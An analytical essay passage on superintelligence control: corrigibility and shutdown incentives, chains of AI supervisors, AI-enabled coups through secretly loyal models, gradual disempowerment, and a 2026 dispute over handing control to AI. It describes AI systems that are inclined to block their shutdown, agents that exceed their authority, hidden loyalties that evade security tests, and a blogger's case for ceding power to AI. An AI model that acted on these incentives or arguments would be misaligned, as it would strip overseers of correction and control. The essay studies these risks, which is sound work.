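Many researchers therefore want a system that accepts correction whether or not it agrees. In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues named this property corrigibility. They looked for a way to modify any goal so that the system would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before.

One method is to compensate the system for being shut down. Suppose that finishing its task is worth 10 by its own measure and being shut down is worth 0, so it has a reason to block the shutdown button. If the designers add a bonus of 10 whenever people press the button, both outcomes are worth 10 and the system gains nothing by blocking the button. The bonus has to be exactly right. At 9 the system would still rather block the button, and at 11 it would try to get people to press it. Even at 10 it has no reason to keep the button working, and it would cut the button's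 wiring if that saved a little effort. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the best Soares and colleagues could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) showed that the difficulty extends beyond this method. He wants a system that shuts down when people press a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Patience makes this worse. A system willing to sacrifice more now for larger gains later is more useful for long projects, but it will also sacrifice more to influence whether it keeps running.

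One of the innocent-looking conditions is that the agent can rank any two outcomes, so that it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Three outcomes are enough to show why that causes trouble:

- A: the system earns 1 and shuts down today.
- B: the system earns 2 and shuts down today.
- C: the system earns 2 and shuts down next week.

Suppose a system would shut down at the same time in outcomes A and B, but at a different time in outcome C. If the system is competent and prefers B to A, it can't consider both exactly as good as C, because then A and B would be equally good. A system that ranks every outcome must therefore have a preference in at least one of the choices between shutting down today and shutting down next week, which gives it a reason to influence the shutdown button.

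Thornley's solution is to give up the complete ranking. His system has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. Having no preference is different from a tie. If two jobs were exactly tied, an extra £10 a year would decide between them, but £10 doesn't sway a person torn between two very different jobs. Similarly, small gains wouldn't lead the system to delay its shutdown.

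This avoids the contradiction, but developers would have to train the unusual pattern of preferences into a real system and confirm that the training had worked. Early experiments used agents far simpler than a superintelligence, in small grid worlds. A system with no preference about how long it runs might also do too little to protect itself from accidents its operators want it to avoid.

Melo and colleagues suggest a cruder method, in which the system would lose more points for running past its allotted time than it could ever earn in reward. This would give it an incentive to stop on schedule. But it would also make the system useless for longer projects, and companies have strong commercial reasons to want AI that can work on its own for months.

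All these results describe agents that consistently maximise something. A trained AI system may not have such consistent preferences. It might then lack the incentive to resist correction, but it would also lack any incentive its designers had devised in theory to make it accept correction. Yampolskiy regards boxes, switches and other external restraints as temporary at best, and thinks a system's motives have to be right from the design stage.

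### Using AI to supervise AI

If people cannot judge a superintelligence's work themselves, they might work up to it through a series of increasingly capable systems. They would check a system slightly more capable than they are, use it to help check the next one, and continue upwards, so that no supervisor faced a system far more capable than itself. One variant is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In 2023 OpenAI planned to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, largely by building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and relying on it for the rest. The company disbanded the team responsible the following year.

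The risk of a mistake grows with each link in a chain of supervisors. If each check is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a takeoff with 32 generations in a year would have a 72% chance of every check being right. At 99.9% accuracy per check, the chance would be 97%. These figures would be better if later supervisors caught earlier mistakes, and worse if flawed supervisors approved flawed successors. Each check would also have to be finished within 11 days.

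Gumbau Mezquita argues that a chain of supervisors can never provide a complete guarantee. A supervisor able to judge everything a general AI system might do must itself be a general AI system, so nobody can permanently certify it either. Adding another supervisor above it creates the same problem one level up.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is a partial counterexample. Lean is vastly less capable than Claude but could still check Claude's proof. A weak but reliable checker can supervise a much stronger system if the stronger system has to supply a proof. Gumbau Mezquita's requirement applies to a supervisor that must work everything out for itself. But somebody has to state the claim precisely before a proof can be checked. That was possible for the Riemann Hypothesis, whereas nobody can write down in Lean what it means for a drug policy or a military plan to leave people better off.

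Where such proofs are unavailable, experiments have generally found that supervision becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the system grows. No experiment has measured how large a gap people could manage with the best available help.

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly exceeded the authority people had given them, most prominently in the attack on Hugging Face. The developers were still able to shut the agents down and so regain control. The incidents are evidence against the hope that people will keep control without effort until AI far surpasses them. They provide little evidence about whether people could regain control of a system that did surpass them, or whether people would by then have given up control voluntarily.

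## Who would control a superintelligence?

If engineers solve alignment and control, so that a superintelligence does what its operators want, the outcome depends on who the operators are and whether anyone can overrule them.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead sufficient for complete world domination. An actor with this advantage could use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) adds that this agency could block any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few rules against violence and otherwise left people alone.

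An actor can have a strategic advantage without using it to take control. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not try to conquer the world. It is unclear whether it could have done so. Readers discussing *Superintelligence 7*, Grace's (2014) summary of Bostrom's argument, pointed out that the United States had few bombs at first and that the Soviet Union had recently recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry.

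Bostrom's case that a leader in AI would gain such an advantage starts from past gaps between rival projects, which usually ranged from a few months to a few years. If takeoff lasts decades, a rival two years behind has plenty of time to catch up. If it lasts weeks, the leader may reach superintelligence before the rival's takeoff begins. Even if the takeoffs overlap, progress speeds up along the way, so the rival could still be far behind when the leader finishes.

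The leading project could use its superior technology to stop others from catching up. Human groups might hesitate, since few governments would accept a 50% chance of ruling the world in exchange for a 50% chance of destruction. Bostrom therefore thinks that a superintelligence acting for itself would be more likely than a human group to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. An obedient superintelligence would leave the choice to its cautious operators, but it might raise their chance of success, for example from 50% to 99%.

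Fear of a rival could be another motive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, says the heads of the leading AI companies worry that a competitor who reaches AGI first could become a dictator, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

### How speed enlarges a lead

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and both follow the same path. At today's pace, the lead is worth 0.25 years of progress. If AI makes research ten times as fast, it is worth 2.5 years:

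0.25 × 10 = 2.5

The rival still reaches every level three months after the leader, but during those three months it faces a system 2.5 years more advanced than its own.

The gap between the leader and its rival widens gradually as research accelerates. On Chan and colleagues' figures for successive doublings of software efficiency, a leader that starts three months ahead has software about 1.6 times as efficient as its rival's. When the leader completes its ninth doubling, the rival has completed just over five, and the leader's software is about 15 times as efficient.

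Chinese models have lagged the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to an Epoch article included in Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*. If progress were ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace.

"The Free World Must Prevail", part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be decisive in war. He compares it to the US-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, when its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

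At ten times today's pace, a head start of two to three years would produce a gap as large as the coalition's. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. That is harder to support, because three months at that pace would equal only 2.5 years of progress at today's, about a tenth of the coalition's lead. A few months would be enough only with much faster progress or a sudden new capability, such as hacking that could shut down an enemy's armed forces.

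Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects a leader in superintelligence to be able to find enemy submarines, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and shoot down any missiles that were left, but nobody has shown that this is possible. A year of progress in AI research is also different from a year of progress in weapons, because somebody has to build and test the weapons.

### What narrows a lead

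Rivals can imitate a leader without stealing anything. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and published a chart showing how its performance rose with the computing power it used. Tom Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), he adds that when companies sell access to their models, competitors can train their own on the outputs.

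A rival can close the gap with a leading developer at once by stealing its model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Aschenbrenner warned that weak security made it almost trivially easy for China to steal from American laboratories. A thief would need enough chips to run the stolen model and would get only the version that existed at the time of the theft. But if that model could do AI research, the thief could use it to start its own takeoff.

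More hardware can make up for worse algorithms. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that better American algorithms might soon be worth as much as a tenfold larger computing cluster, but a rival that could build a cluster ten times the size would cancel that advantage. He estimated that China's home-grown AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia chips for the same performance, and that China had built about as much electricity generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

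Some of these leaks might stop during a takeoff. In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that once AI systems replaced a laboratory's staff, there would be no employees left to leak secrets or spy. The leader would also have better defences against hackers. These changes would protect what happens inside the data centre, but customers would still see the products and could take the robots apart.

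Christiano, who proposed the test for a slow takeoff, argued in a contribution to Grace's summary that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He calculated in 2014 that a team with a $1 billion budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The leading companies now have much larger budgets. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 is about 140 times that team's budget, so Meta would need a roughly 70-fold rise to reach the same scale as the team after its 10,000-fold rise.

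Christiano has also become more alarmed about AI. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two. His main concern there, however, is that AI systems will seize power for themselves.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might be able to dominate without attacking anyone. Davidson considers whether the leader in AI could do it through economic growth alone. When all economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. An industrial explosion might break this pattern, because a country could turn its output into more workers. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

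Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. Larger economies now grow faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output, and the other countries trade freely with one another and start with 40%. By the time the leader's economy has grown about 200-fold, theirs has not quite tripled, and the leader produces 99% of the world's output. Like the takeoff models with an asymptote, this equation must eventually fail, but the leader needs it to hold only until then.

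The leader also needs more than half of world output at the start. The United States produces about 25%, so a trading bloc of all the other countries would outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

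No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on specialised companies in several countries. Davidson imagines that an end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The relative sizes of their economies would stay the same, and if the leader's economy doubled every year, it would return to its previous output in about 19 months.

He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Countries behind the frontier can copy what others have invented, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI systems would probably direct workers in Germany's existing factories, and the resulting robots would be in Germany too. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales, and Chinese companies might take the customers.

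Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely case is a US-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members of such a bloc might fear being outgrown in turn, since if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. He replies that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and that a single leading country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

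He also discusses seizing resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that used a temporary lead to claim the rest would keep an enormous advantage even after others matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space.

The analysis deliberately leaves out military intervention. This is a large omission, because countries with nuclear weapons might intervene rather than let their share of world output fall from 40% to 1%.

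A company would find it harder still. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest in nine months, its capital would have to double every month:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

If a company's capital doubled once a year, Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest. He later thought a company had a better chance than this suggests, because an intelligence explosion in software might come first and make the doublings faster.

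### How a few people could seize a country

Even if one country led the world, somebody within it would give the orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. It describes three routes:

- **Systems loyal to one person.** A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person, and so no longer needs human supporters.
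- **Hidden loyalties.** The people who build an AI system secretly train it to serve them. It passes its security tests, the army deploys it, and it later helps its builders to seize power.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government keep the most capable systems to themselves. They use the systems' skill at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until they can stage a coup.

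Replacing people with AI matters because rulers have always needed others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. A thousand copies of one AI model with the same instructions would probably all make the same choice, so the plot would depend on one decision instead of 1,000.

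AI could also make this check stronger. If developers trained every military robot to refuse illegal orders, a general could not sway the robots with threats or promises of promotion. The main question is therefore who gives the systems their instructions and whether anyone else can verify those instructions.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a coup by the head of a fictional company, OpenBrain. In July 2027 the CEO has hundreds of thousands of superhuman AI coders, expects superintelligence soon and fears losing control of it. The coup goes unnoticed because the scenario assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want but that nobody can check those goals with confidence. That inability to check is plausible, since developers understand little of what happens inside their models. But the same ignorance would make it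 hard for a plotter to be sure that the AI systems had become secretly loyal.

Members of the project guess that, if AI itself doesn't take over, there is a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator. Their figure is higher if it includes several people acting together. In one ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, the government partly nationalises AI in time, and the chief executive becomes one of several members of an oversight committee.

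Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to set and enforce rules against helping with coups, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If an army bought its robots from two companies, a secret loyalty in one company's robots would not give whoever planted it control of the whole army.

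Some of these safeguards are stronger than others. Buying from several suppliers works even if nobody can tell what a model's goals are, whereas an audit for secret loyalties depends on methods that don't yet work reliably. Sharing the best systems would help others notice and resist a coup, but it would also give more people the chance to misuse or steal them. If one supplier fell far behind, its systems might do little to check the others.

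### Kokotajlo's warning

In a post on 8 September 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that even if companies managed to control superintelligent systems, they would have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", because the systems would obey "a tiny handful of people". CBS News quotes the post in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

In an interview broadcast on 24 September, which Burg and Jekielek reported for The Epoch Times, he said that whoever controlled an army of superintelligences would in effect control the country. He said nationalising the companies would only move that power to the president. He wanted the government to make the leading American companies slow down.

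Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed a similar concern that month. He wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*. The warning is notable because Altman would probably be one of the handful of people Kokotajlo described.

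### Companies, governments and coalitions

| Who controls the system | Main source of power | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| A company | It builds the best models and knows first what they can do | The state can take over its offices and data centres |
| A government | It has an army and police, and can seize companies | Courts, voters, officials and other countries |
| A small group in either | It needs few human supporters | Colleagues or auditors who find out in time |
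| A coalition of countries | It could have most of the world's output | Members can object or leave |
| Several rivals | Each is strong enough to resist the others | The other rivals |

A company looks weakest in an open conflict, because it has no army and its chips and electricity supply are within reach of some government. Its best chance of control would be to act before the government understood what the company had, or to make the government dependent on its services. Grace notes that states can easily monitor very large projects but may miss a small one that its founders kept secret from the start. Given today's spending on computing power, a leading project would be hard to hide, though its latest results could be hidden more easily.

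A government has more power to begin with and, in a democracy, more people who can overrule it. But those checks depend on officials who will obey a court instead of the president, and AI could replace those officials. A coalition would be harder for one person to capture, since each member could keep its own systems and staff. It would also decide more slowly, and any member that had the shared technology could leave and compete.

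### One power or several

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he sees risks in one. When one state among many adopts a disastrous policy, others can overtake it, its people can emigrate, and its citizens can see from more successful societies that there is an alternative. A singleton would have none of these corrections. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, distrusts concentrated power for a related reason. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he relies on competition and experiment to expose errors.

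This is the main case for a multipolar outcome, in which several independent actors hold comparable systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties.

Rival powers could also fight each other. Bostrom argues that a singleton could end arms races, which are costly even without a war, and prevent a scramble for resources in space. A world of independent powers might be unable to do either. Competition may favor whatever spreads fastest, including ways of life that nobody would choose.

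Rapid progress would make crises more dangerous by leaving less time for decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Superintelligent advisers might help, but the leaders themselves would think no faster.

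Aschenbrenner considers a close race the most dangerous case, because neither side could pause for safety without falling behind. If a leader seven months ahead spent six months checking its systems, it would have one month left, while a leader two years ahead could do the same and remain far in front. But a lead long enough to allow such caution might also be long enough for the leader to dominate the world.

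How long several powers could coexist depends on how fast technology spreads. If rivals can copy one another quickly, small leads disappear and the balance may last. If they can't, and larger economies grow faster, a multipolar world could turn into a singleton without a war.

Having several powers also doesn't guarantee freedom within any of them. Two dictators with equal robot armies would be a multipolar outcome, and a singleton could be a democracy that deliberately kept different societies within it. The number of powers determines how much outside pressure each one faces, but whether anyone inside can still remove the leaders matters at least as much to the people living under them.

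MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power are feasible only before an intelligence explosion. A company or government that doesn't know whether it will come first has much more reason to accept limits on the winner than one that is already years ahead.

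## Could people lose or give up control without a takeover?

People could lose control of their societies even if no AI system or dictator seized it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many small transfers of work and decisions to AI could cause this. Their argument doesn't assume a sudden jump in capability or AI systems that plot against people, and it applies even if each system does what its users ask. People could also hand over control on purpose, and in November 2026 the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether some of their own staff want that.

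### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems can't run without people, and those that fail to meet basic human needs eventually collapse. Economies and states have always needed people, so nobody has seen how they would behave if they didn't.

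In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers have received about 60% of output as pay for over a century. People therefore do most of the buying and most of the work. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because she earns money from her own work. If AI did all this work more cheaply, her wages would stop, and businesses would have less reason to supply her with coffee. She could not move to other work, as people did when earlier machines took over their jobs, because AI could do that too.

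Companies would adopt AI even if their managers had doubts, since a firm that kept people in charge would lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. Employers also pay payroll taxes on human workers and must follow wage and safety rules that don't apply to AI. Expectations could speed up the change. If students think AI will do translators' work by the time they qualify, fewer will train, and employers who can't find translators will then need AI.

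States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that a state living mainly on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to keep representing its citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, compares this with rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia fits the argument better in another way, because its government spends heavily on citizens who have very little say in how it rules. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but its democracy was well established before it found the oil. This supports the paper's advice to pass the tax early. But the tax would also make governments dependent on AI revenue, so it would protect citizens only if they still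 decide how to spend the money.

Cultures have depended on people to make songs, stories and arguments and to pass them on. AI could replace people as artists and companions, and some of its work might exploit human weaknesses to win attention.

### How the losses reinforce one another

People who lose economic power would naturally ask the state to protect their jobs or share out the profits. But the companies that gain from replacing them can spend those gains on influencing politicians and public opinion. If they succeed, the state that people rely on for help becomes less responsive to them, and the companies can replace more people and have more to spend on influence.

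People could lose control while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people direct 99% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct the other 1%. If the amount people direct grows by 3% a year and the amount AI systems direct grows by 50%, the two are equal after about 12 years. After 20 years, people spend about 80% more than they did at the start but direct only 5% of the total. Output has risen 35-fold, so the usual statistics show a boom.

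In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In the same example, if everyone gets electricity in proportion to spending, the supply has to grow about 19-fold for people to keep the amount they started with. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, and they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

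### Short-sighted government

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds an account of how this could happen inside governments. Policy myopia is the habit of reacting to visible crises and neglecting slower, larger problems. Subramanyam Sahoo, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI would turn this habit into a permanent loss of control in three steps:

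1. AI systems that select information to win attention make dramatic, short-term problems look the most urgent, and governments fund whatever is most visible.
2. Emergencies use up the money and staff meant for prevention. Forecasters leave, and eventually the government can't plan without AI.
3. The AI systems keep applying the values people gave them at the start. When the public's values change, no official has the skill to challenge the systems.

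Elections would continue and legislators would still vote on budgets, but they would be approving recommendations that they could not assess.

In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal way to contest AI decisions. He concludes that these measures delay the outcome without changing it. Both the dates and the conclusion depend on the rates of decline he assumed, which nobody can measure because no government of this kind exists. For example, if officials lose 5% of their capacity each year and can't recover once they have lost half, they reach that point in about 14 years. Halving the rate of loss postpones it to about 27 years. If training replaces skills as fast as they are lost, officials never reach that point.

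Sahoo's stronger remedies for this are constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, some decisions that only people may make, and barriers against turning economic power into political influence. He accepts that these would waste resources. A government would have to adopt them while it still could, and might then fall behind rivals that didn't.

People could also keep legal control of AI systems but depend on them too much to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) judges delegation by whether people can reverse it in practice. A hospital may have the right to switch off the AI system that schedules its staff and drugs, but it won't if nobody there can run the wards without it. Independent backup systems and regular practice in using them make switching off less disruptive. Airlines similarly make pilots practise landing without the autopilot.

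### Would people notice and resist?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction and contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, workers and voters who expected to become powerless might organise against AI long before they lost power. Jedlička doesn't find this especially reassuring, since the result could be serious social conflict. He uses the term "social singularity" for a rupture that the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause.

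Kulveit and colleagues argue that each institution people might use to resist is under pressure from the others. Timing probably matters more than either side acknowledges. A strike works when the employer needs the strikers, so resistance would be most effective early on, when the loss of influence would still be hard to see.

AI itself might solve the problem of people losing influence without realising it. They could ask an assistant whether a new law or contract would weaken their position, and a capable assistant that was loyal to them would give a useful answer. They could also let it negotiate for them. This would help less against competitive pressure to delegate, because a minister who knows that delegating to AI is dangerous may still lose office to one who delegates more.

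*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If such teams are more efficient than people working without AI, but their work reflects human values less well, economically important work could drift away from those values even though a person takes part in all of it.

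Owning a company run by AI agents might protect some people from losing control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a form of company, the A-corp, in which AI agents would act on behalf of a human owner. If the agents' goals diverged from hers, she would have every reason to stop them from spending the company's assets on those goals, but only if she could detect the divergence and her company could afford the necessary checks. Voters without capital wouldn't have this protection. They would rely on the state to tax the owners, and the comparison with oil states suggests that such a state might pay them well but listen to them less.

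A more basic objection is that AI won't take over so many decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that controlling AI will become a growing part of most jobs. If so, human labour remains necessary and the argument fails at its first step. But that forecast is about AI less capable than superintelligence.

### The handover dispute of November 2026

The argument about giving up control on purpose began with a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026 by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which is adapted from the lecture and gives Ball's own views, describes a company whose AI systems do nearly everything, from research to negotiating contracts. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to hand over control. Repeated across the economy, this would end people's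 primacy in the world. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same mechanism. Ball adds that many people in the AI industry already accept this outcome, although they seldom say so openly.

Ball finds this outrageous. He argues that people built civilisation and so should go on running it even if AI systems join the conversation, an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, his remedies include limiting the power of AI systems, restricting knowledge about them to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. The article objects that this would give a few companies, presumably including OpenAI, a monopoly, and that Ball offers no attractive picture of what people would do with the control they kept.

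In November Altman said he wanted "people to have the agency over the future", and Wang published his post rejecting a handover. Then on 25 November the news site Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak summarised the report more precisely, as saying that some employees associated with Amodei think people will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei has consistently supported human oversight and that Anthropic trains Claude to preserve it.

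Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes another detail from Axios, a presentation slide that emerged in a lawsuit and described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". None of this is strong evidence of company policy, because the slide is several years old, the sources are anonymous, and Anthropic's rivals gain if the public associates the idea with Anthropic. Yeni Şafak adds that competitors privately worry talk of ceding control will increase political opposition to the industry.

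Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit reproduced. He called the claim that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI "absurd", and turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". His main argument was about legitimacy. Since ancient Greece, advocates of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but he thinks people should not give up self-determination even if it is true. He thinks the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

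He then distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view of the second is mixed. It could save many lives, but he would be cautious in several areas:

- AI that builds its own successors might improve faster than people can adjust. Anthropic had said earlier in November that it did not expect Claude to be able to do this safely without meaningful human supervision.
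- Some deployments may have to slow down or stop to give workers time to adapt.
- People may not be able to trust AI's work on alignment.

Amodei thinks society, governments, companies and individual consumers should each make some of these decisions. He also said that his rivals sell much the same automation while repeating slogans about human control, which he called "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

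Amodei has a point about his rivals, but it also weakens his distinction between giving AI tasks and ceding government to it. Suppose a finance ministry uses AI to forecast revenue, then to draft the budget, and later to answer legislators' questions about the draft. Ten years later, no official can write a budget without the system, and the legislature votes on what it produces. The ministry only gave AI tasks, and nobody ceded government to it. Gradual disempowerment can therefore happen without the formal transfer of power that Amodei's distinction rules out.

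Obsolete objects to the word "democratic", arguing that a legitimate process would start by asking the public whether to build such systems at all. In a February podcast, Amodei suggested that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values, but said he wouldn't do this yet because legislation is so slow. This comes close to the argument from efficiency that he rejects when autocrats make it. In September he told CBS that a combination of democratic governments might eventually help govern the technology, which would take years to arrange.

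### Is there a stable alternative?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, believes Amodei's denial but doubts that Anthropic or anyone else has another plan. As far as he can tell, every alternative to handing over control is either worse or too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence.

He summarises the views of two researchers who disagree with the silent consensus. One is Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic in 2024 after co-leading the OpenAI team that planned to automate alignment research. His disagreement is some evidence that people at Anthropic don't all share one view. The other is Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI. He thinks people should stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world.

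Barak accepts that people will quickly lose control on the current path. As Mowshowitz reads him, his plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. If dangerous systems double in ability every year and their monitors every two years, a fourfold advantage for the monitors disappears in four years. Slowing the dangerous systems to the monitors' pace would preserve the advantage indefinitely. The plan could therefore be stable only with a cap, which no company could impose on its rivals.

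Mowshowitz's claim that nobody has a plan has some support from inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned in September, the company's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, agreed with him and said that Anthropic had no plan yet. But the lack of a known stable alternative doesn't show that none exists. Mowshowitz's own preference also needs companies and countries to restrain themselves under competitive pressure, so the instability he finds in the other plans could affect his too.

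### The case for handing over

Few people defend a handover as openly as the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He argues that AI systems could come to make better decisions than people because developers can design them to be more virtuous than evolution made people, and because they could be far more intelligent and decide quickly enough to deal with the crises of a takeoff. People have made terrible moral mistakes throughout history, and he thinks it would be suspicious if the present generation were the first to avoid them. He wants AI systems that keep revising their values through reflection, because systems that kept today's values unchanged would preserve today's mistakes.

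He would not hand over control yet. First he wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, do philosophy at least as well as the best people, have stable preferences and would not lock in whatever they currently value. He also wants them to have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company.

He answers the objection that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that voters already hand decisions to representatives. He also expects digital minds to vastly outnumber people. If their welfare counts, keeping all power in human hands would exclude nearly everyone with a stake in the outcome. As a compromise, people could keep the solar system while AI decided how to use the rest of space.

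The other argument for a handover is that refusing won't work. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz, says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but argues that for decades the organisations that did best were those that gave more of themselves over to the coming machine world. Bentham's Bulldog likewise expects people to lose control of most important decisions in the long run, and so thinks the real choice is which AI systems will make them.

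This reasoning would justify preparing for a handover more than starting one. A country that expects to lose a war has reason to plan for defeat, but not to surrender while it might still negotiate. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an online essay, also suggests that AI systems in charge might slow progress, because they could be better than people at negotiating agreements between rivals. If AI can make such agreements possible, it could perhaps do so as an adviser, which would remove much of the pressure to give it power.

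### The case against

Amodei's argument from self-determination doesn't depend on how well AI would govern. A person of sound mind may make her own decisions even if a wiser friend would make better ones, and on this view a society has the same right. The comparison with representatives leaves out that voters can dismiss a representative at the next election. Bentham's Bulldog's account includes giving AI systems control of the legal system, which would leave people with no institution through which to dismiss them.

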